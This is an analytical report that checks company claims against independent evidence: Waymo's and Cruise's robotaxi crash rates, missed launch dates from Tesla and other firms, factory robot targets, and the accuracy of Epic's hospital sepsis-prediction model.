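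Teoh and colleagues calculated the human crash rate from police records for the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Human drivers had about 901,500 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower (rate ratio 0.19, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.32).

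The IIHS result compares best with Waymo's 79% claim, whose data end only a month after the IIHS study's. The retained share is ln(0.19) / ln(0.21) = 1.06, with a range of about 0.7 to 1.4 based on the interval for the IIHS ratio. Using Waymo's current 82% claim instead gives 0.97. Either way, the IIHS study found essentially all of the effect Waymo claimed.

The two analyses reached similar results with different methods. Waymo counted 48 injuries in 56.7 million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted 14 injury crashes in 50 million miles because they excluded minor complaints. Their rate for human drivers is also much lower, at 1.49 per million miles, because they didn't add unreported crashes or weight the rate towards the streets where Waymo drives. These differences make the agreement more convincing, since a single shared mistake is less likely to explain it.

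Two things make Waymo's injury figure look slightly better than it should. The severity of seven of the 64 crashes is unknown, and counting all seven as injury crashes, without adjusting the human figure in the same way, would cut the reduction from 81% to about 72%. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the ones with passengers, there would have been about 29 known or possible injury crashes instead of 21. Having no passengers does reduce the risk of injury on that trip, but it is little evidence of how well the car drives.

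### Why San Francisco and Austin look different

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | All reportable crashes, against humans | Injury crashes, against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 4% higher | no Waymo injury crashes |

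The 4% difference in Austin is almost meaningless because it is based on two crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

San Francisco's figure is harder to attribute to chance, because 25 crashes is a reasonable sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that it may reflect inconsistencies in what gets reported to police. Scanlon and colleagues point out that California doesn't require its crash database to include crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is under the same rule and shows a 71% reduction, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Geography may also contribute, because Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself, while the IIHS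 benchmark covers a wider urban area that includes Oakland. For injury crashes, which the database rule affects less, San Francisco's result is similar to those of the other cities.

San Francisco is also where the choice of benchmark matters most. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is an injury rate of 6.71 per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure. Using it gives a 90% reduction, Waymo's largest among the four cities in the IIHS study. Waymo's cars have fairly similar injury rates across cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while its human benchmarks range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Differences between cities in Waymo's percentages therefore reflect the human drivers, and how Waymo counts their crashes, more than the robotaxis. The combined figure is much more reliable than any one city's.

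### What the check leaves open

Teoh and colleagues did their own analysis, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports, and nobody outside the company has audited the mileage. Still, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to account for the whole 68%, and failing to report a crash would break a federal order. Teoh and Kidd also have a link to the company, having co-written a checklist for studies of this kind with a group that included Waymo staff.

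*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used reports from every company to compare the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. The results fit Waymo's finding that its largest gains are at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but they don't measure how often either group crashes.

Gains for cyclists are less certain. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, based on nine crashes where 65 were expected. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of cyclist crashes of any severity was 1.19 times the human rate, but that ratio is based on three crashes and has an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. The IIHS figure is too imprecise to confirm or contradict Waymo's.

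Neither source shows much about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so it was unremarkable that Waymo had none. Applying Scanlon and colleagues' method to that rate suggests that it would take around 460 million miles on surface streets to demonstrate a 75% cut in fatal crashes, and Waymo had driven 271 million by June 2026. On freeways, where fatal crashes are rarer, demonstrating the same cut would take 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles. Waymo's 95% claim combines deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common, so it is not a claim about deaths alone.

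Crash rates also miss failures that don't end in a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine, which may do serious harm. Fortune reported that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so the episode adds nothing to any crash rate, and its safety page compares only surface streets. A forecaster can reasonably accept Waymo's 82% as a claim about injury crashes on city streets without concluding that the cars handle every road or emergency well.

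### Cruise's missing miles

Cruise announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, in *One Million Driverless Miles*. It then claimed that over those miles its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise later called its human-driver benchmark approximate, in *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, and replaced it with one from a study it had run with General Motors, the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech. With the new benchmark, the claimed reductions rose to 65% and 74%, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*.

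The universities followed ride-hail drivers in leased cars over 5.6 million miles, in the part of San Francisco where Cruise meant to operate. UMTRI (2023), the Michigan institute that led the work, noted that national databases leave out minor crashes and so can't supply a suitable crash rate for this kind of driving. Recording the cars directly was a good way around that problem.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, questioned how the study reached its final number. The Michigan data alone gave 36 crashes per million miles and the Virginia Tech data gave 50, but the combined estimate was 65, higher than either. That can happen legitimately if each method missed crashes that the other caught. Chen and Shladover argued that the study may instead have counted some crashes twice, and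 that it applied a rate from outside its high-confidence area to the whole city. A 65% reduction from 65 crashes per million miles implies about 23 for Cruise, which is 37% lower than the rate from the Michigan data alone.

Chen and Shladover also estimated Cruise's crash rate themselves, using state mileage reports and federal crash reports for San Francisco. They found 44 driverless crashes in 0.73 million miles, about 61 per million, compared with 14 for Waymo and 15.5 for Uber drivers. Uber's figure is probably too low, since its drivers don't report every crash. Cruise's may be too high. Cruise had announced a million miles months before the period ended, so the state reports probably missed some of its driving while the federal reports still included the crashes. Chen and Shladover warned that the samples were too small for firm conclusions.

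The IIHS study also lacked Cruise's total mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes reportable, 38 of them in 2023. Of the 41, 32 happened in San Francisco. At the human crash rate they calculated for that area, people would drive about 13 million miles before having that many crashes. Even at the higher rate for all four cities, they would drive about 8 million. Cruise had just passed one million miles in February 2023, expected to reach two million by the middle of the year, and stopped driverless operations that October. This suggests that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, but it can't be confirmed without the total mileage.

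The reason Cruise stopped also matters for how far to trust a company's reports. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and dragged her. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the agency announced a consent order over the company's failure to report the crash fully. A simple count of injury crashes would have included the event either way, but the omission concealed what the car did after the impact, which was the part the software was responsible for and the part a regulator most needed to know.

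Cruise's 65% stays unscored. A check would need its driverless miles by city and year, which Waymo gives away as a downloadable file.

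## Promised launch dates for driverless cars and factory robots

A launch date is easier to check than a crash rate, because anyone can see whether a product has launched without asking the company for data, but it can be hard to decide what counts as a launch. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the month Musk had named, but with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Musk had promised an unsupervised service, so Tesla met the promise in January 2026, when it began running some of the cars without the employee.

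### Musk's predictions since 2013

Volunteer editors keep a public list of Musk's dated predictions about self-driving Teslas. It starts in September 2013, when Musk said cars should be able to drive 90% of miles themselves within three years. In October 2026 it had 37 entries, of which the editors rated 28 as missed, four as partly met, two as met and three as not yet due.

In this recount, a prediction counts as met if what Musk described happened by the date he gave, or by the end of the range if he gave one. It counts as partly met if a lesser version arrived by then, and as missed otherwise, even if what he described happened later. A prediction is not yet due if its date is still ahead, unless Tesla has already postponed it.

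| Outcome | Editors' count | Recount, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 2 | 3 |
| Partly met | 4 | 3 |
| Missed | 28 | 28 |
| Not yet due | 3 | 2 |
| Not a prediction about readiness | – | 1 |

Three entries change. In October 2024 Musk said Tesla would be producing the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, in 2026. The editors rated this partly met because they considered the car only partly automated, but Cybercabs have carried passengers in Austin without a driver since September 2026, so it counts as met. In July 2025 Musk said owners would be able to add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026. The Verge reported in October that Tesla now says 2027, so this prediction counts as missed. The third entry, a prediction that other carmakers would soon see the value of licensing Tesla's software, drops out.

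That leaves 34 predictions that have come due, of which 28 were missed. The other two, for millions of fully autonomous Teslas and for robotaxis in dozens of major cities, are due at the end of December 2026 and look certain to fail. Tesla's robotaxi service covered eight cities on 3 December, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a report on the company's shareholder meeting.

The 28 misses amount to roughly four broken promises. Sixteen are versions of the promise that a customer's Tesla would soon drive itself with nobody watching, which was repeated for a decade. Six are about robotaxis, four about a trip across the country without anyone touching the controls, and two about early highway driving. The misses are also not independent. When the software wasn't ready in 2019, every prediction for 2019 or earlier that depended on it failed for the same reason. A forecaster who treated the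 list as 28 separate trials would therefore be far too confident about the next promise.

The list isn't a random sample either. Volunteers add predictions that journalists wrote about, and missed promises tend to get more coverage than kept ones. It also covers only Musk. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said in October 2026 that Cybercabs would start running in Dallas the next month. They did, on 19 November. The 82% miss rate is therefore probably too high for Tesla's promises in general. However, a US judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over Musk's forecasts in 2024 on the grounds that they were "corporate puffery".

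### The million robotaxis

In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road", which gave Tesla until the end of 2020, 20 months later. Tesla began rides without a safety monitor 81 months after the promise, about four times as long as Musk had allowed (a slip ratio of 4).

Even that is generous, because it leaves out the promised million vehicles. By 4 December 2026 Tesla had registered 1,958 vehicles for driverless use in Texas (1,224 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys), about 0.2% of the promised number. Including Florida wouldn't change that percentage much, since five of Tesla's eight driverless markets are in Texas and only three are in Florida.

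Registrations also overstate the working fleet, since a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, as IT之家 points out. By late November, riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas (Hale 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders won't have spotted every car, so the number in service was probably between 518 and 1,107.

Musk made several promises about the same event, which makes it possible to see how the slip ratio behaves:

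| Musk's promise | Months allowed | Months taken | Delay in months | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019: robotaxis in 2020 | 20 | 81 | 61 | 4 |
| April 2020: robotaxi software working in 2020 | 8.5 | 69 | 61 | 8 |
| January 2025: unsupervised paid rides in Austin in June | 5 | 12 | 7 | 2.4 |
| September 2025: no safety monitor by the end of the year | 4 | just under 5 | under 1 | 1.2 |

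Musk's 2019 and 2020 promises had the same deadline and both missed it by five years, but the 2020 promise scores twice as badly because it allowed less time. The earlier 2025 promises missed by months and the later ones by weeks. In January 2026 Tesla said it would open in seven more cities in the first half of the year. It opened in Dallas and Houston in April, in Miami three days after the deadline, and in Orlando and Tampa three weeks after it. It had still not opened in Phoenix or Las Vegas in December.

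Tesla's promises about scale have improved much less. In July 2025 Musk said robotaxis would probably be available to half the US population by the end of that year. When the year ended, Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car. A forecaster might reasonably expect Tesla to open in a named city within a few months of the date it gives, but ignore its figures for how many cars it will run or people it will serve.

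### Other companies' dates

Tesla was not the only company to get its dates wrong.

| Company | Promise | Months allowed | Months taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors (Cruise) | November 2017: robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | 25 | 55 | 2.2 |
| Ford | August 2016: cars with no steering wheel in ride-hailing service in 2021 | 64 | never delivered (124 so far) | at least 1.9 |
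| Waymo | March 2018: a self-driving ride service in Phoenix in 2018 | 9 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Aurora | July 2021: driverless trucks in late 2023 | 30 | 46 | 1.5 |

General Motors had promised a launch at scale. In June 2022 its Cruise unit got permission to charge for rides, but only in up to 30 cars, at night, in part of San Francisco, so the figure of 2.2 understates how far the company fell short. Waymo opened in Phoenix in December 2018, but with safety drivers, and it didn't offer the public rides without them until October 2020.

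Ford's score is the most misleading of the four. The company closed Argo AI, the business developing its self-driving system, in October 2022, so the true ratio has no upper limit. Leaving cancelled products out of the table would make the industry look more punctual than it was. When ranking promises or taking a median, it makes sense to treat cancelled products as the worst results.

Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, postponed its launch more than once. But in October 2024 it set a date of April 2025, and by about the end of that April it was running trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. The observer doesn't drive, so the launch still counts, but the cost savings that make driverless trucks attractive won't come until the seat is empty.

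Waymo has kept some kinds of promises better than others. In 2018 it announced orders for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, or up to 82,000 cars in total. In October 2026 its whole fleet was about 4,000 cars (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), about 5% of that total. The words "up to" made the orders options rather than commitments, but headlines at the time gave the full numbers.

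Waymo has done much better on its promises about where it will operate. It promised to add five cities in 2026 to the five it already served, and by September it had reached 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Waymo is behind on rides, however. Its goal was a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, and in October it was giving a little over 500,000. It also wanted 8,000 cars by the end of the year, which meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). More cars may not bring more rides. Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, according to state data compiled in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles had no passenger. September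 was a record month in California, at about 357,000 rides a week, but Waymo would need much faster growth to reach a million nationally. Neither target is due until 31 December, so neither has a score yet.

### Scoring a sceptic

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded the robot maker Rethink Robotics, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every New Year since. His eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), also tracks 20 forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and Brooks found that none of those had come true, even late. This list is better evidence than the one about Musk in one respect, because Brooks chose the forecasts before anyone knew how they would turn out.

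Brooks's own predictions are mostly that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they can fail only if it happens sooner. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a perfect record today but would have been useless to anyone planning for 2026. A sceptic's score should therefore also reflect how close the predicted date was to the actual one.

One of his predictions came close. He said robotaxi services would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo passed ten in 2026, though he also specified that people would drive the same cars at other times, which isn't how Waymo works. He was much further off on a robotaxi that could pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city. He predicted that for no earlier than 2032, but Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. On the scale used for companies,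 he allowed 168 months and the service took 78, a ratio of 0.46. A company whose product took a little over twice as long as promised would have been wrong by the same factor in the other direction.

Brooks agrees that the San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for eight years later, but he doesn't count it as driverless. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, and he argues that in 2018 people took "self-driving" to mean that no human would be involved. One objection is that the staff advise the car but don't drive it, which SAE's definition of Level 4 allows, and that a passenger would struggle to say what was missing.

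Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. Hubbard's California figures suggest they need it much less often. The cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, which is about once every 200 miles. The count may leave out questions that staff answered while the car kept moving.

Brooks has a better argument about what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm first. So many requests came in together that the staff couldn't keep up, and waiting cars added to the congestion until Waymo paused the service. The need for remote help limits how ready the service is, whether or not the cars can be called driverless.

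Brooks's definition would also change the companies' scores. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla employees move stuck Cybercabs remotely. If that disqualified a service under his definition, Musk's slip ratio would be at least 4 and still rising.

Brooks's judgement of Tesla has held up badly under any definition of driverless that allows remote help. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real service and that a car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, started carrying paying passengers eight months later. He had predicted well by assuming that Musk's dates would slip, but he kept assuming it as the delays shrank from years to weeks.

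### Robots in factories

In July 2011 Terry Gou, founder of the Taiwanese iPhone assembler Foxconn, said the company would go from about 10,000 robots to 300,000 the next year and a million within three years. In October 2016, more than two years after that deadline, a Foxconn manager put the number at about 40,000, or 4% of the million promised. That percentage is a better measure of the shortfall than the slip ratio, which was at least 1.75 by then.

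The problem was visible in 2011. Adding a million robots in three years meant buying about 330,000 a year, twice the roughly 166,000 that the International Federation of Robotics counted as sold to factories worldwide in 2011. Amazon, which bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva in 2012, announced its millionth robot 13 years later, in 2025.

In April 2024 Musk said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be doing useful work in the company's factories by the end of that year, and that Tesla might sell it to other companies by the end of 2025. In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build about 10,000 of the robots that year. A year later he admitted that none was doing useful work in the factory, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026). By then, the promise of useful work had a slip ratio of at least 2.6.

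*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Musk now expects sales of Optimus to outside companies to start around the end of 2027. If Tesla meets that date, the slip ratio for outside sales will be 2.2. The expected launch was 20 months away in April 2024 and 14 months away in October 2026, so it came only six months closer in two and a half years. At that pace, outside sales would start in 2032.

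Extrapolating like this is crude and can mislead, as the robotaxis show. In April 2019 their promised launch was 20 months away, and in January 2025 it was five months away. The same arithmetic would have predicted a launch at the end of 2026, nearly a year after the actual one.

There are signs of real progress on manufacturing. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla has started making Optimus on a line in Fremont, California, designed for a million robots a year, and that Tesla's third-quarter report described the output as the first robots of production quality. Musk said the line would take at least a year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week. Foxconn's example is a reason to treat the million as a design capacity until Tesla reports how many robots have left the factory and what work they do.

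### Technology, regulation and cost

Musk has often added that regulators might delay his robotaxis. But Texas passed a law in 2017 letting companies run driverless cars without a special permit, and it didn't introduce a permit system until 2026. If Tesla's software had been ready in 2020, it could have launched there without one, so almost all of the 61-month delay was technical. The Cybercab raises a separate question of federal law because the rules were written for cars with steering wheels, and NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's compliance in September 2026. But the first rides without a monitor were in Model Ys, which have steering wheels.

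Regulation does explain some of Tesla's delays elsewhere. In January 2026 Musk said he expected China and Europe to approve FSD in February. On 3 December, 刘 reported, he was hoping for approval in China and across the whole EU that month. China's delay of about nine months gives a slip ratio of at least 8.5, the worst in this group, because Musk had allowed only five weeks for a decision that was up to regulators.

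Cruise's case is harder to classify. California regulators suspended its driverless permits in October 2023, but they were responding to the company's own conduct. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company had failed to report the crash fully.

Ford and General Motors ended their driverless car projects because of the cost, which slow technical progress had raised. When Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo in 2022, its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable self-driving at scale was still a long way off. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand. Both companies had working prototypes, and Cruise had carried paying passengers. A long technical delay can still lead to cancellation, as it did here, when companies decide that further development would cost more than the eventual business would be worth.

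The causes of Optimus's delays are mostly technical, since Tesla doesn't need a robotaxi-style permit to use a robot in its own factory. Lambert reports that Musk blamed the hands, the AI and the robot's durability. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike skin they don't heal. Tesla also has no source of data for Optimus comparable to the millions of customer cars that supply driving data for FSD. It plans to make between 10,000 and 20,000 robots to generate the data by practising tasks, so it would have to build them before it had shown that one could do the job.

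## Epic's sepsis alert in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors miss many cases. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals, includes a program in its software to detect sepsis sooner.

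Every 15 to 20 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 based on vital signs, laboratory results, medications, diagnoses and other entries in the record. The score triggers an alert when it reaches a threshold set by the hospital, which Epic suggested should be between 5 and 8. The original version is a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk. Epic set the weights using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

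Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than chance. By 2021 about 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, and no independent team had published a test of it.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552 (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64).

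The model's measured improvement over chance (an AUC of 0.5) was between 39% and 50% of what Epic claimed. The lower figure uses the top of Epic's range, (0.63 − 0.5) / (0.83 − 0.5), and the higher figure uses the bottom, (0.63 − 0.5) / (0.76 − 0.5).

Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, which produced these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
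| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and triggered alerts for 18% of hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Re-examining patients every time the score crossed the threshold would have taken 109 evaluations for each case of sepsis found in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

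An alert is most useful when staff haven't already spotted the problem. Of all patients with sepsis, 183 (7%) triggered an alert but had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. The model missed 1,709 patients, of whom 60% received timely antibiotics anyway and about 680 didn't. It therefore flagged 21% of the roughly 870 patients whose treatment was late. It also flagged 17% of patients who never had sepsis, so for the patients who most needed an alert, it did little better than picking people at random.

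### How the definition of sepsis raised the score

Just as Tesla's safety figures depended on what the company counted as a crash, Epic's depended on which patients it counted as having sepsis and when it considered the sepsis to have started. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

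Clinicians who suspect sepsis usually take several steps, such as ordering a lactate test (a blood test that can show that organs are short of oxygen), then a blood culture, then antibiotics. If the recorded onset of sepsis falls late in that sequence, the earlier orders are already in the patient's record and can raise the score, a problem researchers call label leakage. Antibiotic orders were one of the model's inputs. The score may therefore be accurate but add little to what doctors already suspect.

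In an invented example, a model cannot detect sepsis. It gives every patient the same score, plus 10 points if the patient has an antibiotic order. Its developer tests it on 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without. By the recorded time of onset, 60 of the 100 patients with sepsis have an antibiotic order, as do 90 of the 900 without it, because of other infections.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. In 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9), only the patient with sepsis has an order. In 4% (0.4 × 0.1), only the other patient has one. The remaining 42% are tied, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. That is close to the bottom of Epic's range, even though the model cannot predict sepsis in advance. If the developer had used only scores from before the first order, every pair would have been tied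 and the AUC would have been 0.5.

Epic's model also uses vital signs and test results, so the example shows how leakage works but not how much of Epic's figure came from it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect of leakage in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the model three times, each time excluding more of the later predictions. The last time, they excluded all predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

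| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. With predictions made after those orders removed, the model was no better than chance, and the retained share is about zero. (The 0.62 looks like a confirmation of the 2021 result, but the two studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital.)

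Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information is available early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders on record when treatment began, against 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the drop in Epic's model could therefore reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis that early. Either way, Epic's model performed poorly at the stage when a hospital would want a warning.

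Results from Houston also suggest that the alerts came too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments, where the alerts were live. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

### Epic's replies

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the model's AUC of 0.63. Retraining the model on Michigan's own patients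 might have raised the AUC, and Epic later began recommending that hospitals retrain it on their own patients.

Epic also argued that its model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The number is correct, but to find those 183, staff would have had to respond to alerts for 6,971 patients, or 38 for each one found.

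Epic made a better argument to Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had defined sepsis differently from the model. Singh agreed that the definitions differed, and said Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis. Tests that identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had, came much closer to its figures. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had one author who worked for Epic, found an AUC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals, a retained share of 0.7 to 0.9. The model also beat the hospitals' existing warning score, which had an AUC of 0.62. But it reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, so even here staff had often begun to investigate before the alert.

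The evidence on whether the alerts help patients is mixed. Epic said the model had helped clinicians save thousands of lives but gave no count or comparison, so this report leaves the claim unscored. Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. The published version reported 44% lower odds of death after the alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) caution in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the study relied on billing codes, and that staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded milder cases as sepsis. Adding milder cases would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

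A study by MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, is more favourable. It randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the warnings and found that patients got antibiotics sooner with them. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

The model's performance also varied by hospital. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Very ill patients often have abnormal vital signs and test results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes sepsis harder to detect. An accurate figure from one hospital can therefore be a poor guide to the model's performance at another.

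### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that replaced the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, which hospitals can train on their own patients. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset. The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires a measured decline in organ function around the time of a suspected infection.

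Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version. Singh and Andrew Wong, who had led the 2021 study, then helped test it at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, after each system had trained the model locally. The predictive values below are for thresholds that catch 60% of cases, and the warning times cover only the cases the model caught.

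| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria met | AUC before clinicians acted | Positive predictive value | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

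The retained share is between 0.9 and 1.3, or between 0.8 and 1.2 when only predictions made before clinicians acted are counted. Epic's new claim therefore held up. Some of the people who ran this test had previously shown that Epic's old claim did not hold up.

Some of the improvement over the original's 0.63 comes from a different mix of patients. Emergency visits include many people who go home within hours and are easy to distinguish from patients developing sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' test of the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the AUC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The original model also did better in the four-system study than it had in 2021, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. But the revised model beat it at every site on the same patients, so some of the improvement comes from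 the revision itself.

Two weaknesses in the four-system study probably favour the model. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis under Sepsis-3, although the rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch. The researchers also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic says the scores aren't reliable for them. At Michigan that excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

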